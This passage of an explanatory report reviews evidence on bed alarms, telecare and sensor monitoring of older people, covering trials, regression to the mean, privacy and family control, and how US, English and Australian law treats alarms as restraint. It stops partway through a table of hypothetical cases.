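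Pu and colleagues tested whether falls increased when alarms were taken away, whereas trials usually test whether adding alarms reduces falls. Their trial covered 18 wards in Melbourne and 157,037 occupied bed days (one bed day is one patient in a bed for one day) between April 2023 and January 2024. All wards started with their usual alarms, most of them pressure pads on beds and chairs. The wards then switched in pairs, in randomly chosen months. Some were assigned to use alarms for fewer than 3 percent of patients, and others were assigned to use none. Nurses could still use an alarm if they judged that a patient's safety required it.

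The researchers wanted to know whether fewer alarms would be acceptable, and an ordinary test for a difference cannot answer that. A small or noisy trial will often find no significant difference even when one exists. A non-inferiority trial instead sets a limit in advance on how much worse the new practice may be. If d is the fall rate with fewer alarms minus the rate with the usual number, and Δ is the limit, or margin, the new practice counts as non-inferior when

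upper confidence limit of d < Δ

The upper confidence limit is roughly the largest increase in falls that still fits the data. In Melbourne, a committee of managers and clinicians from the participating hospitals chose the margin by majority vote. They had to decide how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time they take and their other effects on patients, such as disturbed sleep. They settled on 2 falls per 1,000 bed days, or slightly under two extra falls a month on a full 30-bed ward.

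On wards that reduced their alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days. The upper limit was 2.00, just below the margin before rounding, so reducing alarms barely passed the test. On wards that were to eliminate alarms, the estimated increase was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not show that elimination was acceptable. It also did not show that elimination was harmful, because the two-sided range for that comparison ran from 2.4 fewer falls to 4.2 more.

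How reassuring the first result is depends on the margin the committee chose. It was prepared to accept an increase of about a fifth over the 9.94 falls per 1,000 bed days on wards with their usual alarms. With a margin of 1.5 falls per 1,000 bed days, the same data would have been inconclusive. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that other hospitals might set a lower margin.

Many wards also failed to follow the plan. Wards in the reduced group met their target in 22 of 45 monthly records, and wards in the elimination group had no alarms in 29 of 45. Two wards were already using few alarms before their switch. These problems made the conditions more alike, which made it easier to conclude that fewer alarms were no worse. On the other hand, patients on the elimination wards were less likely to have a call bell and phone within reach, which might have caused falls unrelated to alarms.

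Patients on the elimination wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but they did not rate their sleep as better overall, perhaps because other things on a hospital ward also woke them. The 1,319 patients who answered the questionnaire had a mean age of 70, and the researchers could not include some patients with reduced cognitive capacity. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about the people with dementia for whom staff often choose alarms. The trial also found no significant change in injuries or reported medication errors, although one might expect fewer interruptions to reduce medication errors.

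### Telecare and the move into a care home

Telecare has a harder task than a bedside alarm, because it can delay a move into care only if it prevents enough danger at home to change a decision that families usually make for several reasons. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports on ATTILA, a trial that tested whether telecare can delay that move for people with dementia or similar cognitive difficulties. The trial included 495 people living in the community in England.

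The ATTILA trial randomly assigned 248 people to a full package and 247 to a basic one. Both groups had an assessment of what equipment might help. Those assigned the full package were then to receive everything the assessment indicated, such as reminders, sensors and a response service, while the others could have only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. A person in the basic group who fell could therefore still press a pendant if she remembered it.

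The main result was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people in two groups enter care among those still living at home. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means people with the full package entered care more slowly. The trial's full report, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home*, gives an unadjusted ratio of 0.76 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01). By chance, the people with the full package started out slightly better at everyday tasks such as washing and dressing, and people who manage such tasks tend to enter care later. After the researchers adjusted for this, the ratio was 0.84 (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12).

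An adjusted ratio of 0.84 means that people with the full package entered care at a rate 16 percent lower than those in the basic group, but the interval runs from 37 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a large reduction, from 50 to 35 percent, in the share of people entering care within two years, so they could have missed a modest delay. There is no sign that the full package prevented falls, which were recorded as serious adverse events for 86 people who had it and 88 people in the basic group.

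Judging by the reasons people moved, telecare may make some moves into care less likely and others more likely. Fourteen people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage daily tasks, against 29 in the basic group, though the difference in ability at the start may explain some of this. Five moved because of wandering, against 13. But 12 people with the full package moved because of concerns about safety, against 4 in the basic group. Howard and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have made families more aware of danger. For example, a daughter who gets an alert every night when her mother goes to the toilet may decide that her mother can't live alone, even though her mother has made those trips safely for years. The numbers are small, and among so many comparisons a few will differ by chance.

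People with the full package also had fewer quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life and counts a year in full health as 1. By the participants' own ratings, the difference after two years was 0.105, equivalent to about 38 days in full health. The researchers urge caution because many ratings were missing and the calculation did not adjust for differences between the groups at the start. When carers rated the participants' quality of life, the groups did not differ. The result is weak evidence that telecare did harm, and it does not support the idea that more equipment improved people's lives.

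The full package did not relieve relatives either. Davies, Brini and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, followed the carers for 24 weeks and found no differences in burden, anxiety or depression, even among live-in carers and spouses, the two groups they expected to be under the most strain. They stopped at 24 weeks because about half the carers had left the study by the end of the second year, so they could have missed a slower effect. Many carers also had little room to improve, as the average burden score at the start was just under 30 out of 88, which counts as mild to moderate.

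Many ATTILA participants did not get equipment that suited them, which is the strongest argument against treating the trial as a general test of telecare. Assessed needs, staff recommendations and the equipment installed often did not match, and better matching might have produced better results. Howard and colleagues respond that the mismatch reflects how English social care worked in practice, so the trial tested what a council would have provided. The results are therefore good evidence about telecare as services usually provide it, but not about what carefully chosen devices could do. The Whole Systems Demonstrator, an earlier British trial of telecare, also found no overall reduction in moves into care homes, although it had not specifically recruited people with dementia.

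### Why before-and-after results look better

Recent figures from Dorset are much more impressive. After six care homes there installed sound and motion sensors, falls dropped by 49.2 percent and unwitnessed bedroom falls by 58.2 percent, according to BCP Council. Ambulance callouts dropped by 63.7 percent and hospital transfers by 79.3 percent. Five of the six homes saw positive outcomes. One home liked the system enough to keep paying for it after the public funding ended, according to Al-Ittihad.

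These percentages compare the same homes before and after installation, without comparing them to similar homes that did not install sensors, so regression to the mean could have affected the results. When people select something because of an unusually high measurement, the next measurement tends to be closer to the average because the first was partly due to chance.

Suppose 1,000 residents all have the same risk, 1.7 falls a year, and their falls occur at random. In any one year, about 243 of them will fall at least three times, with an average of 3.5 falls each. If homes then put sensors in those residents' rooms and the sensors have no effect, the same residents will average 1.7 falls each the following year, and the homes will report that falls have dropped by half.

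Real residents differ in risk, and someone who fell often last year usually is at higher risk than her neighbours. Regression to the mean is therefore smaller in practice than in this example, but it doesn't disappear. It should matter most where homes reserve sensors for people who have just had several falls. The homes in Lancashire and South Cumbria chose high-risk residents for their camera lamps, which went to 80 homes over two years, according to NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026). Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* reports about a third fewer falls there. Some of that reduction may be real, since the lamps also light the room when a resident sits up, which could help her even if no one responds.

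A whole home's fall rate can also regress to the mean. The Local Government Association's *Dorset Council* describes homes joining by responding to an invitation, and a manager is more likely to respond after a bad winter. Ally Cares, which supplied the sensors, lists high numbers of unwitnessed bedroom falls among the problems before the pilot. A home with 60 residents and 1.7 falls per resident each year would expect about 26 falls a quarter. Chance alone will occasionally produce 35, and a return to normal would then look like a 27 percent reduction. This could account for part of the Dorset result, but probably not for a drop of nearly half across six homes. Hospital transfers are rarer than falls and fluctuate more, so the reduction in transfers, though the largest in percentage terms, is one of the least certain results.

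Recording may have changed as well. Ally Cares says that ways of defining, recording and escalating falls varied before the pilot. If homes agree on a narrower definition when a project begins, the number of recorded falls drops even if residents fall just as often. A home that compares two years is also partly comparing different people. In TELEHPAD, 38 of the 213 residents died within the year. Staff who know that their home is in a pilot may take more care. However, sensors that detect previously unnoticed falls should raise the count. If that happened in Dorset, the true improvement could be larger than the reported one.

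Researchers can remove some of these distortions without a randomised trial by comparing people who had sensors with similar people who did not. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this on a cancer ward in South Korea in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*. They used age, sex, number of diagnoses and length of stay to match 3,002 admissions from the two years before the hospital installed cameras with 3,002 from the two years after a transition period. The software monitored eight shared rooms and alerted nurses when a patient was lying or sitting on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist.

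Patients had 17 falls with the cameras and 20 without, or 1.02 and 1.29 per 1,000 patient days. This 21 percent reduction could easily be chance because there were so few falls. Patients in the later period also had higher fall-risk scores, and after adjustment for this the estimate pointed towards more falls with the cameras, though it was also very uncertain. Six falls with the cameras caused injuries, compared with four without. The study is too small to rule out either a useful or a harmful effect. The same software had detected 99.7 percent of falls in a performance test, so a good test result is weak evidence that a system will prevent falls. One of the paper's authors works for the company that makes the software.

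Lee and colleagues think the alerts often came too late, because several of the postures that triggered them occur when a patient has already fallen. They contrast the alerts with remote human observers, who each watch 12 to 15 patients and can speak to them through a loudspeaker or call the ward nurse. One hospital project using such observers reported 14 percent fewer falls. Another found 39 percent fewer falls with injuries but no change in falls overall. A third, in which software flagged changes in a patient's balance to the observers, reported 59 percent fewer falls. The better results may be because an observer can see a patient climbing over a bed rail and tell him to wait. However, these studies also mostly compared wards before and after the monitoring was introduced.

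| Evidence | Comparison | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| TELEHPAD (Sawadogo and colleagues) | Random assignment, residents followed for the year | 19% fewer per resident |
| ATTILA (Howard and colleagues) | Random assignment, full against basic package | 86 people against 88 |
| Korean cancer ward (Lee and colleagues) | Matched admissions from earlier years | 21% fewer, compatible with chance |
| Dorset (BCP Council) | Same homes, before and after | 49% fewer |

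The largest reduction comes from the study with the weakest comparison. Better technology could partly explain this, since ATTILA and TELEHPAD tested equipment from the 2010s and the Dorset sensors date from 2025. But the newer equipment was also tested with weaker study designs, so these examples can't show how much each contributes. A randomised trial of a current system in care homes would separate the two. Until there is one, buyers should expect smaller reductions than the pilots reported.

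In western Sweden, the regional health service is installing motion sensors for up to 2,400 hospital beds after a pilot reported up to 67 percent fewer falls. Siira, Gyberg and colleagues (2026) plan to study the effects until 2028, and write in *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals* that robust evidence remains limited. They also cite a Swiss pilot in which such a system missed about 30 percent of falls, for example when patients rolled out of low beds. Their project will observe the rollout without assigning wards at random, so it may not fully settle whether the sensors prevent falls.

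### What carries over from hospitals to care homes

The problem of response time carries over most clearly from hospitals to care homes, where it is probably worse. If hospital nurses need about a minute to reach a patient who is getting up, a single night worker in a home with 60 residents will often need longer. The weak results for bed and chair alarms in hospitals therefore give little reason to expect the same alarms to prevent falls in care homes. Sensors that detect the first signs of restlessness might give the worker more time, but earlier warnings are less certain and would bring more false alerts. Alerts that someone has already fallen add more in a care home than in a hospital, because a resident alone behind a closed door may have nobody nearby, while a hospital patient has staff and often other patients close by.

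Care homes are also better placed than hospitals to learn from falls. The Melbourne patients who completed questionnaires had stayed in hospital for eight or nine days on average, which leaves staff little time to find a pattern in a patient's falls and act on it. Staff in a care home may know a resident for years. If the case reviews produced the benefit in TELEHPAD, they should help more in care homes than on wards, whether or not a camera is used.

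The Korean results are weak evidence of either success or failure in care homes, because the ward generally did not admit patients with substantial cognitive impairment or limited mobility, who make up much of a care home's population. It is also uncertain how well remote observers would work there. A spoken warning may help a patient who understands that a nurse is coming, but it could frighten or confuse a resident with moderate dementia who hears a voice in an empty room.

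Alarms that disturb sleep are likely to matter more in a home, where a resident would have to live with them indefinitely. Homes therefore have good reason to try using fewer, but they should not copy the Melbourne margin of two extra falls per 1,000 bed days. At 1.7 falls per resident per year, a nursing home has about 4.7 falls per 1,000 bed days, less than half the rate on the Melbourne wards. Two more would be an increase of 43 percent, or 44 extra falls a year among 60 residents, which few managers or families would accept. A home that wants to remove alarms needs a smaller margin, which takes far more data to test, so it would have to run the trial with many other homes.

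## What alerts do to daily life and family relations

Fall counts can't show what alerts do on the many nights when nobody falls. Suppose the 84-year-old woman lives in her own flat and her daughter's phone rings each time she gets up. She may change her behaviour, staying in bed when she needs the toilet so as not to wake her daughter. Even if she doesn't, she loses some privacy because her daughter now knows how often she goes. If the daughter then cites the alerts to insist on a night carer, they have also affected who holds power in the family. These effects often occur together but need different remedies. For example, a higher threshold might let the mother get up without waking her daughter, but the daughter could still look through the record in the morning.

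### Routines that change to avoid alerts

Clara Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed people who lived with such alerts. A non-profit housing organisation in an American city had offered a sensor system called QuietCare in six buildings of subsidised flats for six years. The system, described in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* (Berridge, Chan and Choi, 2019), has sensors for the bathroom, bedroom and front doors, the refrigerator and the temperature. It raises an alert if nobody comes through the bedroom door in the morning, someone stays in the bathroom beyond a set time, or nothing moves in the flat for a long period. A call centre rings the resident first, then her relatives, and in some cases the emergency services if nobody answers.

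Rules like these can trigger alerts for harmless habits. Someone who sleeps in a living-room recliner doesn't come through the bedroom door in the morning, and someone who is slow in the bathroom may exceed the time limit. LeadingAge, summarising a Guardian article about Berridge's research, reports that some older people stopped sleeping in a recliner to avoid sending their families false alerts. Others described rushing in the bathroom, which could itself cause falls, according to the study. A longer time limit would reduce the pressure to hurry but delay help for a resident who had fallen.

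The researchers interviewed 20 residents (five of whom had given up the system), 11 emergency contacts (mostly relatives) and ten staff. Interviews on this scale can show that alerts change routines and why, but not how often. In *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, Berridge attributes the disruption to assumptions about how older people live that designers had built into the technology. Residents also resisted by refusing the system, giving it up or using it in ways she calls creative "misuse".

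Such adjustments also make the data less useful. If a resident goes to bed only to avoid setting off an alert, the software records a more regular routine than she would otherwise have, and her family may take this as a sign that she is well.

Few people wanted the system. After six years, the six buildings had 23 users, even though a subsidy kept the price at 5 to 15 dollars a month. Another eight people had stopped within the past year, about a quarter of everyone who had used it in that time. According to the social workers, none of the more than 200 Russian-born residents ever signed up. Most of them already had a push-button alarm through Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and they wanted help from a person. Asian-born residents often accepted the sensors to appease a social worker, and they stopped using them at the highest rate. Some Chinese- and Korean-born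 residents did not want early intervention, the system's basic aim, if they became severely ill, so even accurate alerts would not benefit them.

### Nine cases from the ATTILA trial

ATTILA, the English trial that found no clear delay in moves into care, included an ethnography, in which a researcher observed people in their homes. *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) reports on nine cases from the group that received the full package, involving ten people with dementia or milder impairment and ten caregivers. The researcher spent 208 hours with them over 60 visits. The team deliberately chose cases that differed in the severity of dementia, the family relationship and the equipment, so the findings show a range of ways people live with the devices, but not how common each one is.

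Some devices worked only because a relative put effort into them. Violet Draper (all names are pseudonyms) had a pendant that was supposed to detect falls automatically. It missed one, and she did not press its button because she didn't want to be a bother. Her son replaced the pendant with a wrist device and kept reminding her to press the button if she fell. When she later fell and broke her leg, the new device also missed the fall, but she remembered to press the button.

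People ignored a device when something familiar served them better. Mary and Michael Stewart, who both had dementia, did not seem to notice their electronic calendar, but Michael could read the date from wooden calendar blocks across the room. Sam Brown switched off a sensor that played his daughter's voice reminding him to lock the front door, because it annoyed the rest of the household whenever they fetched their shoes. He left the silent box by the door, and seeing it was enough to remind him, although a log of activations would have shown no use.

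Lillian Campbell, who had severe dementia, tore out the cable of the sensor under her mattress, much as the 84-year-old woman unplugs hers. Whatever she meant by this, she was then watched more closely than before, because her son Kenneth bought a CCTV system and watched her downstairs rooms on monitors in his living room upstairs.

Devices also changed how often relatives visited. Arthur Clyde's son Mark worked from his father's house on weekdays and used to visit at weekends too, to check whether Arthur had heated up and eaten his meals. Once Arthur wore a fall detector, Mark visited less often at weekends and phoned to ask about the meals instead. A fall detector doesn't monitor meals, so Mark now relied on the memory of his father, who had moderate dementia.

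### Reassurance and how researchers measured it

Mark said that the fall detector gave him "peace of mind", and caregivers in other cases often used the same words. This is a benefit, especially for relatives who live far away, but they can also feel reassured by a system that is wrong. Lauren Smith lived in another county from her father, Christopher, and followed his movements through an app on her tablet. She was pleased that the app showed him keeping active when he was alone. The fieldworker, who rarely saw Christopher leave his chair, noticed in the fifth month that the dog kept jumping onto the couch in front of the sensor. Lauren then began to wonder how much her father really moved.

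Caregivers described relief in conversation, but the trial's questionnaires found that caregivers with the full package were no less anxious or burdened after 24 weeks. Both findings may be right, since Lariviere and colleagues describe the sense of security as episodic. A daughter can feel relieved each time she checks an app without being less strained over six months. New chores, such as Thomas Draper's reminders to his mother, may also offset some of the relief.

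The best result for residents' own wellbeing comes from the Whole Systems Demonstrator, the earlier British trial. Lariviere and colleagues report that telecare slowed the decline in participants' mental health-related quality of life over 12 months. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score because the trial had a comparison group, but the trial excluded people with dementia.

Satisfaction scores can nevertheless be high. In *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (2026), Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues reported on 48 people with low incomes and several chronic conditions in the American Pacific Northwest, nearly all of whom had motion sensors at home for six months. They rated how likely they were to recommend the system at an average of 8.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. However, 15 of the 63 people who had agreed to take part withdrew, 14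 of them before installation, and some because of privacy. The score therefore comes from people who were willing to live with sensors. It may also reflect human attention, since community health workers and nurses contacted participants 1,060 times in response to alerts. Participants strongly preferred phone calls to automated messages.

Most of the Dorset homes made fewer night checks, which may be another benefit, but counting the homes that changed their rounds doesn't show whether anyone slept better.

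Families often hope above all that monitoring will let a relative stay where she lives. In *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities*, Patel and Gunnarsson (2012) compared two similar facilities over 12 months and found fewer falls and higher resident retention in the one that had QuietCare, a product of GE Healthcare, where Patel worked. Because there was only one facility in each group, any other difference between them, such as better management, could explain the result. The retention figure also includes residents who stayed but might have preferred to leave.

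### What relatives and staff come to know

Alerts reassure relatives and staff by telling them things about the resident, who may not realise how much they know. *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* (Berridge, 2016) found that staff in the buildings with QuietCare chose not to tell residents why they were checking on them after an alert. Staff worried that residents would feel intruded upon and become dissatisfied with the system. They also knew that many residents did not understand how much it did and would be alarmed. A resident could therefore mistake a call prompted by her bathroom sensor for ordinary friendliness. Staff may have meant well, but they withheld information that residents would have needed in order to object.

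People can also forget that they are living with sensors. *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi, 2022) notes that people generally become less aware of passive monitoring over time. The paper discusses TIHM, an English home monitoring service that grew to cover more than 600 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment during the pandemic. Unobtrusive sensors make a home feel less like a place under surveillance, but they are also easier to forget, especially for people with memory loss. A visible sensor or a regular reminder would keep the resident aware of the monitoring, but it would also make her feel watched.

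Berridge and Wetle (2019) found in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* that privacy was closely tied to everyday freedom. They interviewed 18 women who lived alone and received Meals on Wheels, an American service that delivers food to people at home. The women were 77 on average, had several chronic conditions and needed help with some daily tasks. The interviewer described location tracking, activity sensors and round-the-clock web cameras, and used cards to ask how each would affect the women's safety, independence, privacy, freedom, family relationships, social life and self-esteem.

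One woman said she would be afraid to go to the refrigerator for something she wasn't supposed to eat if she were on camera. Most of the mothers worried that monitoring might expose a romantic relationship, and one who opposed the sensors told the interviewer at the end that she was in love. Some of the women thought a location tracker would give them the confidence to go out, because someone could find them if they fell or felt threatened, but they were also uneasy about their children knowing where they were.

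Researchers often describe monitoring as a trade in which older people give up some privacy to stay at home longer. Berridge and Wetle, citing a review that concluded older people will accept this trade, object that privacy and independence are not separate goods, because people need privacy to live as they like. The effect on independence also depends on how relatives use the information. If a daughter acts only when her mother may have fallen, the mother may well gain independence overall. But if the daughter also comments on what her mother eats and who visits, the mother loses some of the independence that monitoring was meant to preserve.

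People's opinions of a technology they have not used may not predict how they would live with it. Tian (2024) analysed 60 interviews with older people and their formal and informal caregivers in German-speaking Switzerland. Interviewees worried more about wearables and room sensors than about robots, perhaps because robots were less familiar. In a home-monitoring study that Berridge and Wetle cite, acceptance was high, but 60 percent of users had concerns about privacy or information security, and these concerns grew after a year of use.

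### Who receives the information and who decides

For ten of the women, Berridge and Wetle also interviewed one adult child separately. The table shows how many in each group were open to using a technology now or in the future.

| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

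Whenever a mother and her child disagreed, it was the child who favoured the technology, so the figures imply six disagreements about cameras. If mothers and children were equally likely to be keener, all six would go the same way by chance only about three times in a hundred. Berridge and Wetle warn against generalising from the numbers, since the sample was small and most participants were white. The direction is still striking, and it fits other research they cite, in which family caregivers valued safety more and autonomy less than the older people did.

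The children's confidence is more worrying than their enthusiasm. All ten thought their mothers would not understand the devices' basic functions, but every mother could explain what information each device collected, who would receive it and how. Seven children did not think it important for their mothers to understand fully, and nine were confident they could persuade them. Three were already considering a camera and insisted it would not affect privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. When dementia is involved, families may avoid the conversation altogether. Berridge (2024) reports that caregivers are reluctant to include the person with dementia because the discussion is difficult, especially if they disagree.

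Whoever receives a monitoring device's data can act on it first. In the ATTILA ethnography, William Anansi, who had dementia, carried a GPS tracker. His daughter Claire hoped it would let him go out when he wished and let her find him if he got lost. One day he left without telling her, and the tracking service located him at a market he often visited for Caribbean food. Claire rang to tell him to come home and asked the operator to tell him too. He didn't answer for ten minutes, then said he had had lunch. Nothing in the account suggests that he was lost. The tracker made it safer for him to go out, but it also let Claire call him back from an ordinary outing.

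Many systems are designed to send information to relatives. *A Multiple Stakeholder Perspective on the Drivers and Barriers for the Implementation* describes how the Dutch municipality of Breda paid for motion sensors in the homes of older people living alone. Relatives and other informal caregivers followed the residents' activity and received alerts on a phone or tablet. Fritz and colleagues instead tried a system that sent each alert to the resident first, then to a support person, and then to a community health worker. The system used mild names for alerts to avoid frightening or judging anyone, such as "Homebody" when someone had not gone out.

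Residents responded to only 1.6 percent of the 4,719 initial emails and 7.8 percent of the follow-up text messages, while community health workers and nurses responded to 78 percent of the alerts. The residents' low response rate is not surprising, given nearly four alerts per person a week. Residents who want a say may need a phone call, like those QuietCare's call centre makes, rather than another message.

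An older person who hears about an alert first may still lack control over it. Berridge (2022), in *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, defines control as an ongoing ability to decide whether information is collected, what it covers and who sees it. A mother who gets a copy of every alert lacks this control if she can't stop the alerts from going to her daughter. A system could let her share a possible fall with her daughter but keep her bathroom visits private, and change these choices later. Her ability to do this would be a better test of whether monitoring serves her than her having once agreed to it.

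Relatives and professionals can also take decisions away from residents after incidents the residents did not cause. Mrs Archer, another ATTILA participant, had a device that switched off her cooker automatically. Her granddaughter stayed overnight, burned some food and put the hot pot on the worktop, which started a fire. The housing manager, with the approval of the family friend who cared for Mrs Archer, decided to remove the cooker. Mrs Archer had wanted to keep cooking her own Caribbean food, and wondered whether the care worker who would now prepare her meals would "cook her food right".

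### Whom the researchers asked

Much of the evidence on daily life leaves out people with dementia, even when it includes residents.

| Research | Residents | Others | People with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuietCare buildings (Berridge and colleagues) | 20 | 11 emergency contacts, 10 staff | Not recruited |
| Meals on Wheels clients (Berridge and Wetle) | 18 | 10 adult children | Excluded if they showed signs of it |
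| ATTILA ethnography (Lariviere and colleagues) | 10 | 10 caregivers | All, including one with mild impairment |
| Low-income homes (Fritz and colleagues) | 48 | Notes by health workers and nurses | Excluded |

Only one of these four projects set out to include them, and the newest did not. Other studies included no residents. ATTILA's analysis of burden and anxiety covered carers, and the Melbourne interviews about alarm fatigue covered nurses. Carers and nurses can report their own strain, but they can't speak for residents. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers, in which the caregivers consistently underestimated how much autonomy, control, safety, family and not being a burden mattered to the person they cared for. Residents may therefore disagree even when a survey of relatives finds monitoring acceptable. Lariviere and colleagues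 describe earlier interviews in which people with dementia disliked what they saw as unnecessary surveillance, while caregivers thought the risks justified it.

People with dementia can often say what they think of a device if the question doesn't depend on memory. The ATTILA fieldworker asked participants "What are you doing?" while they were doing it, instead of asking them to describe a typical day. He came back month after month, so he could see when their answers and habits changed. This took about 23 hours per case, far longer than a questionnaire, but a questionnaire would probably have missed the silent box by Sam Brown's door and the Smiths' dog.

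## When monitoring becomes restraint

QuietCare's alerts led some users to give up sleeping in their recliners, which limited what they did in their own homes even though nobody strapped them down or locked them in. In the broadest sense, restraint is a measure that limits a person's freedom of movement. Legal definitions vary by country, and some could cover an alarm that only makes a noise.

### Observation, assistance and persuasion

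When an 84-year-old woman gets up at two in the morning, a sensor that messages the night worker only observes her, and she can still walk to the toilet. The worker who comes may assist her by offering an arm, or try to persuade her to put her slippers on first, but she still decides where she goes. If the worker stands in the doorway until she gives up and lies down again, the worker restrains her, however gently. The same alert can lead to any of these outcomes, so a home can't tell from the device alone whether residents are being restrained.

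Persuasion can become restraint before anyone touches the resident. Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, threatening force to make someone do something they resist is restraint. Australia's Aged Care Rules (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) do not count hands-on guiding as physical restraint if it is a reflex that steers someone away from harm. This exemption would cover a worker who catches a resident's elbow at a wet patch on the floor. It would probably not cover one who steers her back to bed every night, because a nightly routine is unlikely to count as a reflex.

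Spoken messages are harder to classify as persuasion or restraint. Malinsky and colleagues intend their patrol robot's request to sit down as persuasion, but a woman with dementia may take a voice in the dark for an order.

### Defining restraint by device or by effect

A definition by device lists objects, such as belts, vests and full-length bed rails. An inspector can apply it by walking through the bedrooms, and two inspectors will usually agree. But the list goes out of date as new products appear, and it treats every resident alike, even though a partial bed rail may help one resident pull herself up and keep another from getting out of bed.

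Under a definition by effect, a measure is a restraint if it stops this particular person from moving as she could without it. Such a definition can cover products that nobody had thought of when the law was written, including software. But the effect is hard to determine, because a resident who has given up trying to leave her chair looks much like one who is happy to sit there.

Most legal definitions of restraint start with the device's effect on the resident and add other criteria, such as whether the resident can remove the device or why staff are using it. These added criteria cause most of the disagreements between countries.

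### Tag F604 in American nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates American nursing homes, issues a manual for inspectors that sorts violations under numbered tags. Tag F604 covers physical restraint. The current text took effect on 25 April 2025 with CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025). CMS's list of changes to F604 includes only the quoted regulations and the examples of violations, so the guidance on alarms is older.

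F604 defines a physical restraint as something that is attached to or next to the resident's body, that she cannot easily remove, and that restricts her freedom of movement or normal access to her own body. "Easily" means that she can take it off on purpose, in the same way that staff put it on. A lap belt is therefore a restraint for a resident who cannot deliberately undo the buckle.

CMS applies this definition to position-change alarms, including pressure pads, bedside mats, clips on clothing and infrared beams. Such an alarm is a restraint if the resident is afraid to move in case she sets it off, perhaps because the noise would embarrass her or disturb other people. A device that has this effect counts as a restraint even if staff did not intend it. Elsewhere, CMS writes more cautiously that an alarm residents can hear "may have the potential effect of a physical restraint".

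Door and lift alarms that warn of unsafe wandering are not classed as position-change alarms. But inspectors must also look into any other device or practice that may restrict movement, physically or psychologically, so a door alarm that scares a resident away from the corridor could still cause problems for the home at inspection.

F604 gives relatives less power than many of them probably expect. A home may use a physical restraint only to treat a medical symptom, and CMS states that falls generally do not qualify. A resident's representative may ask for a restraint or refuse one, but cannot demand one where no medical symptom requires it. The home may not even seek permission in such a case, and a doctor's order without clinical evidence is not enough. This ban does not cover an alarm that does not restrain the resident, so if the 84-year-old woman's daughter asks for a bed alarm, the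 home has to find out whether her mother is afraid of it.

That may be hard when the mother has moderate dementia. Inspectors rely on observation, interviews and records, and the alarm's record can mislead them. Suppose she got up twice a night before the alarm arrived and now never gets up. She could be lying awake in a wet bed, though the home may count the change as a success. CMS lists incontinence, reduced mobility and disturbed sleep among the possible results of an alarm that acts as a restraint.

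The agency also finds no evidence that physical restraints, which here include bed rails and position-change alarms, prevent or reduce falls. The hospital trials described earlier are consistent with this finding for alarms. So a home can't easily justify an alarm on safety grounds if it frightens a resident into staying in bed.

### England and Australia

Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (government online text, including changes known to be in force by 13 August 2026), a person in England and Wales restrains another by using or threatening force to make her do something she resists, or by restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. A resident who sits quietly behind a locked door may therefore be under restraint even if she has never tried to open it. The Act's official notes give as examples pulling someone away from a road, putting a seat belt on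 her and sedating her for treatment. All three can be proper, so restraint is not necessarily wrong in English law.

The Act protects a carer who intentionally restrains someone lacking capacity only if the carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint is proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Harm to other people does not count under this section of the Act, as the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) points out in *Deprivation of liberty*. Deprivation of liberty is a separate category. English law defines it through Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to a judgment on The National Archives' website, and the UK Supreme Court ruled on it in 2026.

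Australia has the widest definition. Section 17 of the Aged Care Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) defines a restrictive practice as anything done to a person that has the effect of restricting their rights or freedom of movement. The Aged Care Rules name five kinds: chemical, environmental, mechanical and physical restraint, and seclusion, which means confining someone alone. Each applies only if the primary purpose is to influence the person's behaviour. Primary Health Tasmania's *Aged care reform update* (2026), a set of training slides from March, still uses this framework.

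A practice may meet the general definition of a restrictive practice without belonging to any of the five kinds. Suppose staff use an audible alarm only to learn that a resident is up, but she stays in bed because of the noise. The alarm is not a mechanical restraint, because the staff's purpose was not to influence her behaviour. But it restricts her movement, and the Act allows the Rules to add examples without narrowing the general definition, so the alarm would still be a restrictive practice.

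Which rule applies also depends on the setting. F604 applies to nursing homes. The Australian rule on consent to restrictive practices applies in approved residential care homes, and QLS Proctor's *Restrictive practices in aged care* (2026) notes that these do not include private homes or retirement villages. The English section can also apply to relatives who look after someone lacking capacity at home, so it is the most relevant of the three when a son installs a lock himself.

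### Six cases

The table applies the wording of each law to six hypothetical cases. A court or an inspector could read some of them differently.

| Case | F604, United States | Section 6, England and Wales | Act and Rules, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent alert to staff | No, unless it makes her afraid to move | No | None of the five kinds, but arguably a limit on privacy |
| Audible bed alarm | Yes, if she is afraid to set it off | Arguable | Yes, if it keeps her in bed |
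| Location tag | No | No | None of the five kinds, but arguably a limit on privacy |
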